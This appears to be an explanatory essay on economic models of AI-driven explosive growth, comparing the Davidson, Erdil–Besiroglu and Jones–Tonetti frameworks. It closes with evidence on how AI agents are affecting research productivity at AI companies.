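To estimate how fast growth would be, which the inequality does not show, Erdil and Besiroglu use a second model, in which technology does not improve and people just build more AI workers. They put the cost of the hardware for one AI worker at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The average American worker produces well over $100,000 a year, so the output of an equally productive machine would soon cover the cost of several more. Output would grow more than 30 percent a year if people saved at least a fifth of it, which is an ordinary saving rate.

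This result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as the central estimate, each AI worker costs $150,000 instead of $15,000, and people would have to save their entire income. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall enough to make up the difference in a little over eight years. But these figures cover only computing, and many jobs also need a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

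### The explosion condition

Erdil and Besiroglu treat technology as a single quantity, while Davidson and colleagues separate it into AI software, computer hardware and general technology, each with its own research sector and β. The separation matters because hardware has a much lower β than the economy as a whole.

The size of the AI workforce in their model depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how many dollars people spend on chips. Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent. That increase feeds back into the size of the AI workforce in several ways:

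- **Software research.** If machines do a share a_S of the tasks, research effort rises by a_S percent, and software efficiency eventually rises by a_S/β_S percent.
- **Hardware research.** In the same way, the computing that a dollar buys rises by a_H/β_H percent.
- **General research.** TFP rises by a_G/β_G percent. Higher output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output again, so the total gain is a_G/(β_G · ℓ) percent, where ℓ (the labour share) is the share of income that goes to workers. People spend part of the extra output on chips.
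- **Production.** If machines do a share a_P of the work in producing goods and services, output rises by ℓ · a_P percent directly, and by a_P percent after capital has caught up. This also pays for more chips.

Growth is explosive if the original 1 percent comes back as more than 1 percent:

a_S/β_S + a_H/β_H + a_G/(β_G · ℓ) + a_P > 1

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same logic to feedback loops in general. They multiply the percentage responses along a loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of separate loops to get their combined strength.

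With λ at 1, β is about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The labour share is about 0.6. The condition becomes

a_S + 5 · a_H + 0.54 · a_G + a_P > 1

A task in hardware research therefore counts as much as five tasks in software research or production, and about nine in general research. The thresholds follow directly:

- If machines do the same share of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.54 times that share, so growth becomes explosive at about 13 percent.
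- If they work only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17 percent.
- If they work only in hardware research, it is 1/5, or 20 percent.
- If they work only in software research, even complete automation brings the total to exactly 1, which is the boundary.

Complete automation of general research contributes only 0.54, which is too little on its own.

Fully automating production also brings the total to exactly 1. Growth is then constant instead of accelerating, but the rate could be very high. The economy of $15,000 AI workers, for example, grows 30 percent a year without any new ideas. Living standards could therefore rise a great deal by 2040 even if growth never accelerates.

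Automation also raises growth well before the threshold at which growth becomes explosive. If a 1 percent increase in AI work leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, the total increase is 2 percent. If each increase is instead 90 percent of the one before, the total is 10 percent. Most of automation's effect therefore comes near the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, long-run growth doubles when machines do 8 percent of tasks and becomes explosive at 13 percent.

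### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which machines do all the software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. In this simulation, output and technology become infinite within six years.

The condition shows why so little automation elsewhere is enough. Software research contributes 1, and the other sectors contribute 0.05 × (5 + 0.54 + 1), or about 0.33, for a total of 1.33. The result also depends less on the disputed returns to software research. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, r for software needs to be only about 0.67 instead of 1, because hardware keeps improving and people keep buying more of it. Most published estimates of r are above 0.67.

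The date of the singularity is less certain than the prediction that growth will explode. Davidson and colleagues start the simulation from recent trends in AI, which are extremely fast compared with the rest of the economy. They note that the world's stock of AI computing power had doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality had fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. If every starting growth rate were half as high, the singularity would take about twice as long to arrive, or roughly twelve years. The date also depends on when machines begin doing all the software research, because the simulation starts at that point.

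GDP might look fairly ordinary for much of those six years. If machines do 5 percent of production and the AI workforce grows a thousandfold, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.05, or 1.41, once capital has caught up. Gains from research would add to this, but AI could still advance enormously before GDP rose by a comparable amount.

The gap could be even wider. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI software run faster, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI might improve rapidly at the narrow tasks that speed up its own development but slowly at nursing or construction. In the explosion condition, a_S would then be close to 1 while a_P stayed small.

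### How much depends on chips?

Two-thirds of the 7.54 comes from hardware research. The hardware β of 0.2 is an estimate based on Moore's law up to 2014. As transistors approach the size of atoms, further improvements may take much more research. The estimate is also based on transistors per chip, but the relevant measure here is useful computing per dollar.

The table shows how the thresholds change with the β for hardware when everything else stays the same. A β of 0.3 is the estimate based on TFP in the semiconductor industry, 1 would match the β for software, and 3.1 would match the β for the rest of the economy.

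| β for hardware | Equal automation everywhere | Software and hardware research only | Hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% (boundary) |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | Not possible |

Automating about a third of all tasks would be enough to transform the economy, even if chips became as hard to improve as everything else. But the claim that a modest amount of automated chip research could do the same depends on the Moore's law estimate.

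Hardware also has the slowest feedback loop. Researchers can test a new algorithm in days, while a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. Hardware contributes the largest term in the explosion condition, but its loop is the least likely to meet Ord's requirement for a singularity, which is that cycle times shrink towards zero. Delays are less of a problem for the weaker claim that growth would be very fast. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of AI workers, spreading investment over a few years lowers the growth rate only slightly.

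### Can machine work make up for scarce human work?

The 13 percent threshold also assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between tasks, which means that each doubling of work on the automated tasks raises total work by the same percentage. With 13 percent of tasks automated, a millionfold increase in machine work would raise total work about sixfold, even if people still did the other 87 percent at their old pace.

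For most real jobs, it is hard to believe that a millionfold increase in automated work would raise output sixfold. A hospital with a million times as many automated diagnoses but the same number of surgeons would not treat six times as many patients. If σ is 0.5 instead, the formula for a fixed share of automated tasks limits total output to 1/(1 − 0.13)^2, or about 1.32, times its original level. Even unlimited machine work would then raise output by only about a third, and growth would not explode.

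The history of ordinary computers also counts against free substitution. Computers have taken over filing, telephone switching and much of bookkeeping. Nobody knows exactly what share of work this was, but if it was close to 8 percent, the baseline model implies that long-run growth should have roughly doubled, which did not happen. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show in an extension of the model that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

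The thresholds are best read as the minimum automation that could produce an explosion under favourable conditions. They are useful for comparing sectors because they show how much more leverage hardware research has than general research. They are a poor guide to what will happen when AI does 13 percent of the world's work.

### Explosive growth can take a long time

An economy can meet the explosion condition and still grow slowly for generations. Suppose each 1 percent rise in output raises the growth rate by ε (epsilon) percent of its current value. If growth starts at a rate g, output becomes infinite after

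1 / (ε · g) years

In the earlier example of software with a β of 0.5, ε was 0.5 and g was 100 percent a year, which puts the singularity two years away. The world economy grows about 3 percent a year. With the same ε, the singularity would be 67 years away, and growth would take 60 years to reach 30 percent a year. With an ε of 0.1, growth would take 300 years to reach that rate.

Davidson and colleagues write in their column that an economy just past the threshold might take "many decades" to explode. A forecast therefore depends less on whether growth is mathematically explosive than on how fast AI is already improving and how far past the threshold automation goes. Regulation could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would hold back such valuable technology for decades, and point out that England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers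 failed to contain the industrial revolution. But slowing AI for ten or twenty years would be much easier than stopping it, and would make a large difference to a forecast for 2040.

### Would the growth come from research at all?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that forecasters pay too much attention to research. American labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about the same amount, so research accounted for about a fifth of the growth. Capital investment accounted for about half, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

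They also note that employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is probably about five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. AI companies would therefore earn more by automating ordinary work than research, and technology would then improve partly through experience gained in the larger economy, without formal research.

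The estimate of a fifth probably understates how much growth research makes possible, because better technology also leads firms to install more capital. If capital earns 40 percent of income, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually lead to about 0.67 points of growth in output per hour, which is 35 percent of the total instead of 20. Without new ideas, most of the growth from capital would also fade. But including this extra capital affects the comparison between research and production less. Erdil and Barnett point out that even if research produced all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 1 percent more research would raise output by only about 0.3 percent, half the effect of 1 percent more labour.

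That is almost exactly the ratio in Davidson and colleagues' condition, where a task in general research has a weight of 0.54 and a task in production has a weight of 1. The two groups therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Even if general research were a fifth as valuable as production, the threshold for equal automation would rise only from 13.3 to 13.9 percent. They disagree mainly about AI research itself, where Davidson and colleagues expect strong feedback from software and chips.

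Epoch AI doubts that software research can accelerate for long without more computing power. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing has been estimated at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if σ were similar in AI research, an acceleration would stop before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Manufacturing is a weak guide, because a factory worker without machines can produce very little, while an AI researcher with few chips can at least choose experiments more carefully.

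*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Epoch AI discusses software but leaves out research on chip technology. This omission is serious if the β of 0.2 is roughly right, because chip research is then the largest term in the condition. But chip research also needs laboratories, factories and supply chains, and automating those would look much like the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect.

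### Which jobs would machines take first?

Erdil and Barnett also think that machines will take over many ordinary jobs before they can do all of a researcher's work. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. An AI that could do all of these tasks could probably also do most office jobs.

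This argument is good for medicine but weaker for AI software, which doesn't involve handling tissue samples. The reply on the forum gives several reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the machines are expensive to run. Their employers know the work well and have detailed records of it. Regulators do not require a human to do it, though they may in medicine or law. An occasional brilliant idea is valuable in research, so machines that often make mistakes can still be useful, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time.

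The order in which jobs are automated affects how much warning people would have. If machines took over ordinary jobs first, unemployment and productivity figures would show the change years before growth became explosive. But chip and software researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so machines could take over a large share of their work with little effect on national statistics.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that software research alone will produce runaway progress soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil put the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That is later than Kokotajlo's forecast but still not far off, and full automation would also complete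 the loop in which more output produces more workers, regardless of which jobs machines took first.

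## How far do tasks left to people hold growth back?

Better machines add little to output if the economy also depends on weak links, which are essential tasks that machines cannot do. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation by AI follows past patterns. In the same model, incomes can become infinite shortly before 2060 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Critics think even this faster scenario may be too slow, because AI could take over new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

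### Weak links in a two-task economy

Suppose that housebuilding consists of two tasks, design and construction, which cost the same, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

output = 2 / (1/design + 1/construction)

If both tasks start at 1, output is 1. Twice as much design work raises output by a third, ten times as much raises it by 82 percent, and a hundred times as much raises it by 98 percent. No amount of design work can more than double output, because people still have to build the houses. With σ at 0.3, unlimited design work would raise output by only 35 percent.

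As tasks become plentiful, they also become cheap. After the tenfold increase, design accounts for 9 percent of costs, down from half. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a similar pattern in computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The share had risen in the late 1990s, presumably because firms were still finding new uses for computers.

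Nobody has directly estimated σ between tasks for the whole economy. Economists have estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One survey puts that elasticity at 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because firms also hand new tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. They use a σ of 0.3.

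### Perfect machines in part of the economy

How much would output rise if machines could do some tasks perfectly and in unlimited quantity? If those tasks now make up a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The housebuilding example shows why. Each task adds a term to the denominator in proportion to its share of costs. If design becomes unlimited, its term, a share s of the sum, falls to zero and leaves 1 − s. When σ is 0.5, output therefore rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Other values of σ change the exponent on 1 − s.

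| Share of costs that machines take over | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would then raise GDP by 19 percent. According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones also gets 19 percent in his 2026 essay, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. That result matches a σ of 0.2.

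These gains are one-off, but they could still raise growth substantially for a while. A 19 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling it.

The formula is also pessimistic because it holds the amount of other work fixed. People who lost cognitive jobs would look for other work. If everything that firms now use for cognitive work could move to the remaining tasks without any loss, those tasks would expand by half and the total gain would be 78 percent. Few accountants would be as productive working as electricians, so the true gain probably lies between 19 and 78 percent.

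Weak links also make losses larger than gains. With σ at 0.5, losing 90 percent of a task that makes up 2 percent of costs would cut output by 15 percent, while an unlimited supply of it would add only 2 percent. Charles Jones therefore warns that AI's harms could arrive sooner than its benefits. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do great damage long before AI had added much to growth.

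### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti assume that firms give a task to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply. At that moment the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives them an equation for growth:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

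The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of TFP growth. Between 1950 and 2023, TFP in American private business grew 1.2 percent a year, and capital received 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. This gap contributes 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points, to annual TFP growth, so the baseline is close to zero. That result is more plausible because official TFP figures already exclude gains from education. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950 was.

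Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. They find that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent.

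The loss is smaller in individual industries. Farming would have lost 28 percent of its TFP growth since 1950. If automation had stopped in 1987, car making would have lost 57 percent of its later growth, retail and software 50 percent each, and computer manufacturing 20 percent. The losses are smaller partly because the later starting date leaves less time for them to build up.

For these calculations, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, but no such data existed. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. For private business as a whole, the share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

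This is weak support for such a precise result. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower limit on machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. The 87 percent figure also falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to an implausible 134 percent if σ is 0.5. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results and said they planned to improve it.

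The general point is more certain than the number. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, most growth comes from extending machines to new tasks, and improving them at tasks they already do adds little. An AI system that writes flawless code but can do nothing else would eventually be unable to raise GDP any further.

### Two simulations of the future

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. To represent the difficulty of finding ideas, they set β to 3 and λ to 1, based on Bloom and colleagues' work. They simulate two cases starting in 2020. In one, machines improve as they have in private business as a whole, and in the other they improve as they have in the computer industry.

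| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income in 2040, compared with the initial trend | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| Income in 2060, compared with the initial trend | 1.13 times | Infinite, if machines can eventually do every task |

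Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But if past patterns continue, the two paths look almost the same for the next 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, puts the date of infinite income about two centuries away if machines can do everything.

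Growth is much faster in the computer case because the feedback is stronger. With past patterns, a 1 percent rise in output eventually leads, through research and automation, to a further rise of 0.95 percent. This feedback is slightly too weak for growth to explode unless machines eventually do every task. If people's share of the tasks instead shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the population grows 1 percent a year, economic growth climbs very slowly to a steady 19 percent a year. In the computer case, the further rise is 2.06 percent, so each rise in output leads to a larger one.

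A value of 0.95 is so close to 1 that small changes to the model can greatly change its long-run results. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, σ was 0.5 and the feedback strength was 1.40, and growth exploded, though only after about 178 years by a rough calculation. The forecasts for the next few decades are more stable. In updated simulations that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, income in 2060 is 15 percent above trend if past patterns continue. Growth in the fast case is higher than before, reaching 13 percent a year by 2040.

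The fast case is more a thought experiment than a forecast. In it, the economy grows at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual rate, and at more than 6 percent by 2030. If the economy instead began to behave like the computer industry in 2026, income would follow the same path and become infinite in the mid-2060s.

### Weak links inside research

Research also consists of tasks that depend on one another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a given research budget would produce results if AI did some of these tasks. About two-thirds of research spending goes to people, and the rest to equipment, buildings and materials. If σ is 0.5, making everything except the people infinitely productive would make research 2.25 times as fast.

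The formula for the whole economy would give only 1.5. The results differ because a laboratory can use the money it saves on machines to hire more researchers, whereas the economy-wide formula leaves the other tasks unchanged. But AI cannot replace a particle accelerator or a building. If it could do only half of the work that equipment and materials do now, research would speed up by 44 percent at most.

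Having machines take over researchers' own tasks makes a much bigger difference. The table shows the most that research could speed up if machines were infinitely good at every task they did.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however productive the machines are. Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls quickly as they take over more tasks. If machines did 60 percent of the tasks, they would need to be about a hundred times as productive as they are now, but at 80 percent, about ten times would be enough.

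The σ of 0.5 has some support. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. But they compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different machines, so the estimate may not apply to AI. Jones also argues that in economics, his own field, a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists do not understand the economy millions of times better as a result.

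The limits differ between fields. Nearly all of the work in pure mathematics or software design is thinking, so AI could speed up progress there enormously, but drug developers and particle physicists have to wait for experiments. Experiments may also limit AI research more than it appears, if they compete for scarce computing power.

With a β of 3, a 2.25-fold increase in effective research effort would eventually raise TFP by only 31 percent. Benjamin Jones warns of "double bottlenecks", because weak links in production can limit the value of new ideas even when research is fast.

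### Forecasts for the next decade

Some economists expect AI to add very little to growth in the near term. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

Neither forecast comes from the formula for perfect machines, but the formula can put their size in context. With σ at 0.3, perfectly automating about 2 percent of the economy's work, roughly the size of the software industry, would produce a gain of 1 percent. A gain of 7 percent would require perfectly automating about 15 percent of all work. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past patterns, income in 2040 is only 3 percent above trend, or about 0.15 points a year over two decades, which is nearer the low end.

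Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Weak links are one reason two people could expect equally capable AI but one could forecast much lower growth than the other.

Conversable Economist adds that the weak links need not be human tasks. AI cannot create more land, and companies and governments may take years to reorganise around AI. Charles Jones's example of slow adoption is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race between driverless vehicles.

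### Could AI take over tasks faster than earlier machines did?

Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation assumes that AI will be like earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist could have written it ten years ago. He suggests several changes, including

- research that companies aim at the bottlenecks, instead of general ideas that improve machines at every task
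- a separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI
- values of β and λ that change because AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose better projects
- digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI
- tasks that people and machines do together, so that better machines also make people faster at the bottlenecks

The separate loop for AI is probably the most important omission. Jones and Tonetti have a single stock of ideas, so software cannot improve faster than everything else and then help to improve itself. Directed research may make less difference than Coey expects, because firms have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes their efforts. Digital workers would also make little difference by themselves, because the model already allows machines to do any task they can do more cheaply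 than people. They would matter if they became cheap and versatile much faster than past machines did.

Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, expects this. He thinks that robots able to do most physical work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so the data would not show a recent change in the pace of automation. McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck, and that energy shortages would then be more likely to limit growth.

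McCluskey's forecast depends on progress in robotics. His evidence for rapid improvement, such as METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, comes largely from cognitive tasks, and he assumes that physical tasks will follow. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades are mostly physical or personal: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

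Even a few tasks that stay human could hold down measured growth. As manufactured goods became cheaper, people would spend a growing share of their income on the remaining human services, which improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. McCluskey answers that some human services, such as professional sport, are not needed to build more factories and robots. That is true, but GDP also includes sport and care. The machine economy could therefore expand very quickly while measured GDP grew much more slowly.

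The revisions to the model suggest that the low σ explains less of the slow growth in the simulations than McCluskey, who attributes almost all of it to σ, believes. Assuming past patterns continue, income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January version, where σ was 0.5, and 13 percent above it in the March version, where σ was 0.3. It was 15 percent above trend in the May version, where McCluskey reports a σ of 0.2. Jones and Tonetti refit the model to history each time, so other settings changed too. Still, the forecast moved by a few points despite the large change in σ. Letting machines improve as fast as computers had a much larger effect, raising the gain from 13 percent to infinity.

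The reason is that a steady rate of automation keeps removing weak links. If capital's share of income stays constant and machines take over x percent of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds

x / (1 − σ)

percentage points to annual growth. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 points. For growth of 30 percent a year, x would have to be about 21. Machines would then take over half of the remaining tasks every three years or so, whereas at the historical rate it takes about forty.

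This is also why growth can still explode in Davidson and colleagues' extended model, even with σ below 1. Tadepalli roughly estimates that 69 percent of the remaining human work in AI research is automated each year. That would be more than fast enough for growth to explode, but nobody has found a rate close to it in the economy as a whole.

### Why one explosion takes forty years and the other six

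Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches infinite output in six years, while Jones and Tonetti's fast case takes almost forty, even though both groups take estimates of diminishing returns from Bloom and colleagues.

| | Jones and Tonetti, computer case | Davidson and colleagues, six-year case |
|---|---|---|
| β | 3 for ideas in general | About 1 for software, 0.2 for chips, 3.1 for general technology |
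| σ | 0.3 | 1 |
| Starting speed | Machines become 10% more productive a year | AI computing power doubles every seven months, and the computing needed for a given model falls by two-thirds a year |
| Automation | Machines take over tasks gradually, as they become cheaper than people | Machines do all software research and 5% of everything else from the start |
| Research effort | Grows with GDP | Grows with the number of AI workers |

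Diminishing returns explain less of the gap than the β of 3 suggests. In the computer case, each 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 10 percent more productive. β is therefore 3/10, or 0.3, when measured by machine productivity instead of ideas. This is close to Davidson and colleagues' value for chips. With past patterns, β measured this way is about 0.7.

The starting speeds differ much more. At 10 percent growth a year, machine productivity doubles in seven years, while the stock of AI computing power has been doubling in seven months. If the starting growth rates in Davidson and colleagues' model were a seventh as high, the explosion it predicts would take about forty years, even with σ at 1.

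σ matters more for whether the explosion reaches the rest of the economy. If machines stay at 5 percent of ordinary production and σ is 0.3, the formula for perfect machines puts the gain in GDP at about 2 percent, no matter how fast AI software and chips improve. For a six-year explosion in total output, machines would also have to take over most other work within those six years. At the end of 2023, by ChatGPT's count, people still did about a fifth of the tasks in American business, and at the historical rate they would still do about 17 percent of them six years later.

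## What has AI done to research and productivity so far?

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the routine work at the leading AI companies. Progress at Anthropic, one of these companies, has probably become about twice as fast. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it has had no clear effect on American productivity. All of this is consistent with the growth models, because a burst of progress doesn't show how quickly ideas will get harder to find.

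### Agents inside the AI companies

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23 percent to 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

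These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show what share of all research AI can do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks people delegate. Researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind the company's latest models, although a few had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

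Agents' working hours have grown much faster than their success rates. By October each OpenAI researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of continuous work by one agent) a day, 11 times as many as in May. If an agent got as much done in a workday as a person, the total daily work per researcher, including the researcher's own, would have risen from 1.5 to 6.7 workdays, more than fourfold in five months. With λ at 1, software progress would have sped up just as much.

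No effect that large has appeared yet. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Most of the period came before the surge in agent use, and new models take months to train, so some of the effect may not have appeared yet. An agent-workday is probably also worth much less than a researcher's day.

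OpenAI's staff still value the agents highly. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, each person gets about 67 percent more done with agents. This estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but it is far smaller than an elevenfold increase.

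### Has AI research sped up?

The best evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the general ability of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by the company's version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this share very uncertain.

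The change looks much larger when measured by output. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount.

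Software progress alone may have sped up by more than 1.9 times, because the index also rises when companies use more computing power. If software accounted for 46 percent of the earlier growth, the share that Tadepalli uses for METR's time horizons, and computing power kept adding to the index at the same rate, software progress would have to be about three times as fast for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast.

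There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI research has improved most, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

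If Imas and Garicano are right, the company may be getting more progress mainly because it does more research, in which case research productivity need not have risen. The cause of faster progress is also hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single new method can therefore speed up progress without AI helping with AI research.

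### Research that is hard to check

AI agents do much worse when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on computing. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions. They graded the agents' results and rejected both.

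The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the team, says the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious goals within a day. When an AI reviewer pointed out weaknesses, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

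Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But a second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways, and Epoch AI found similar problems in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded their work by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

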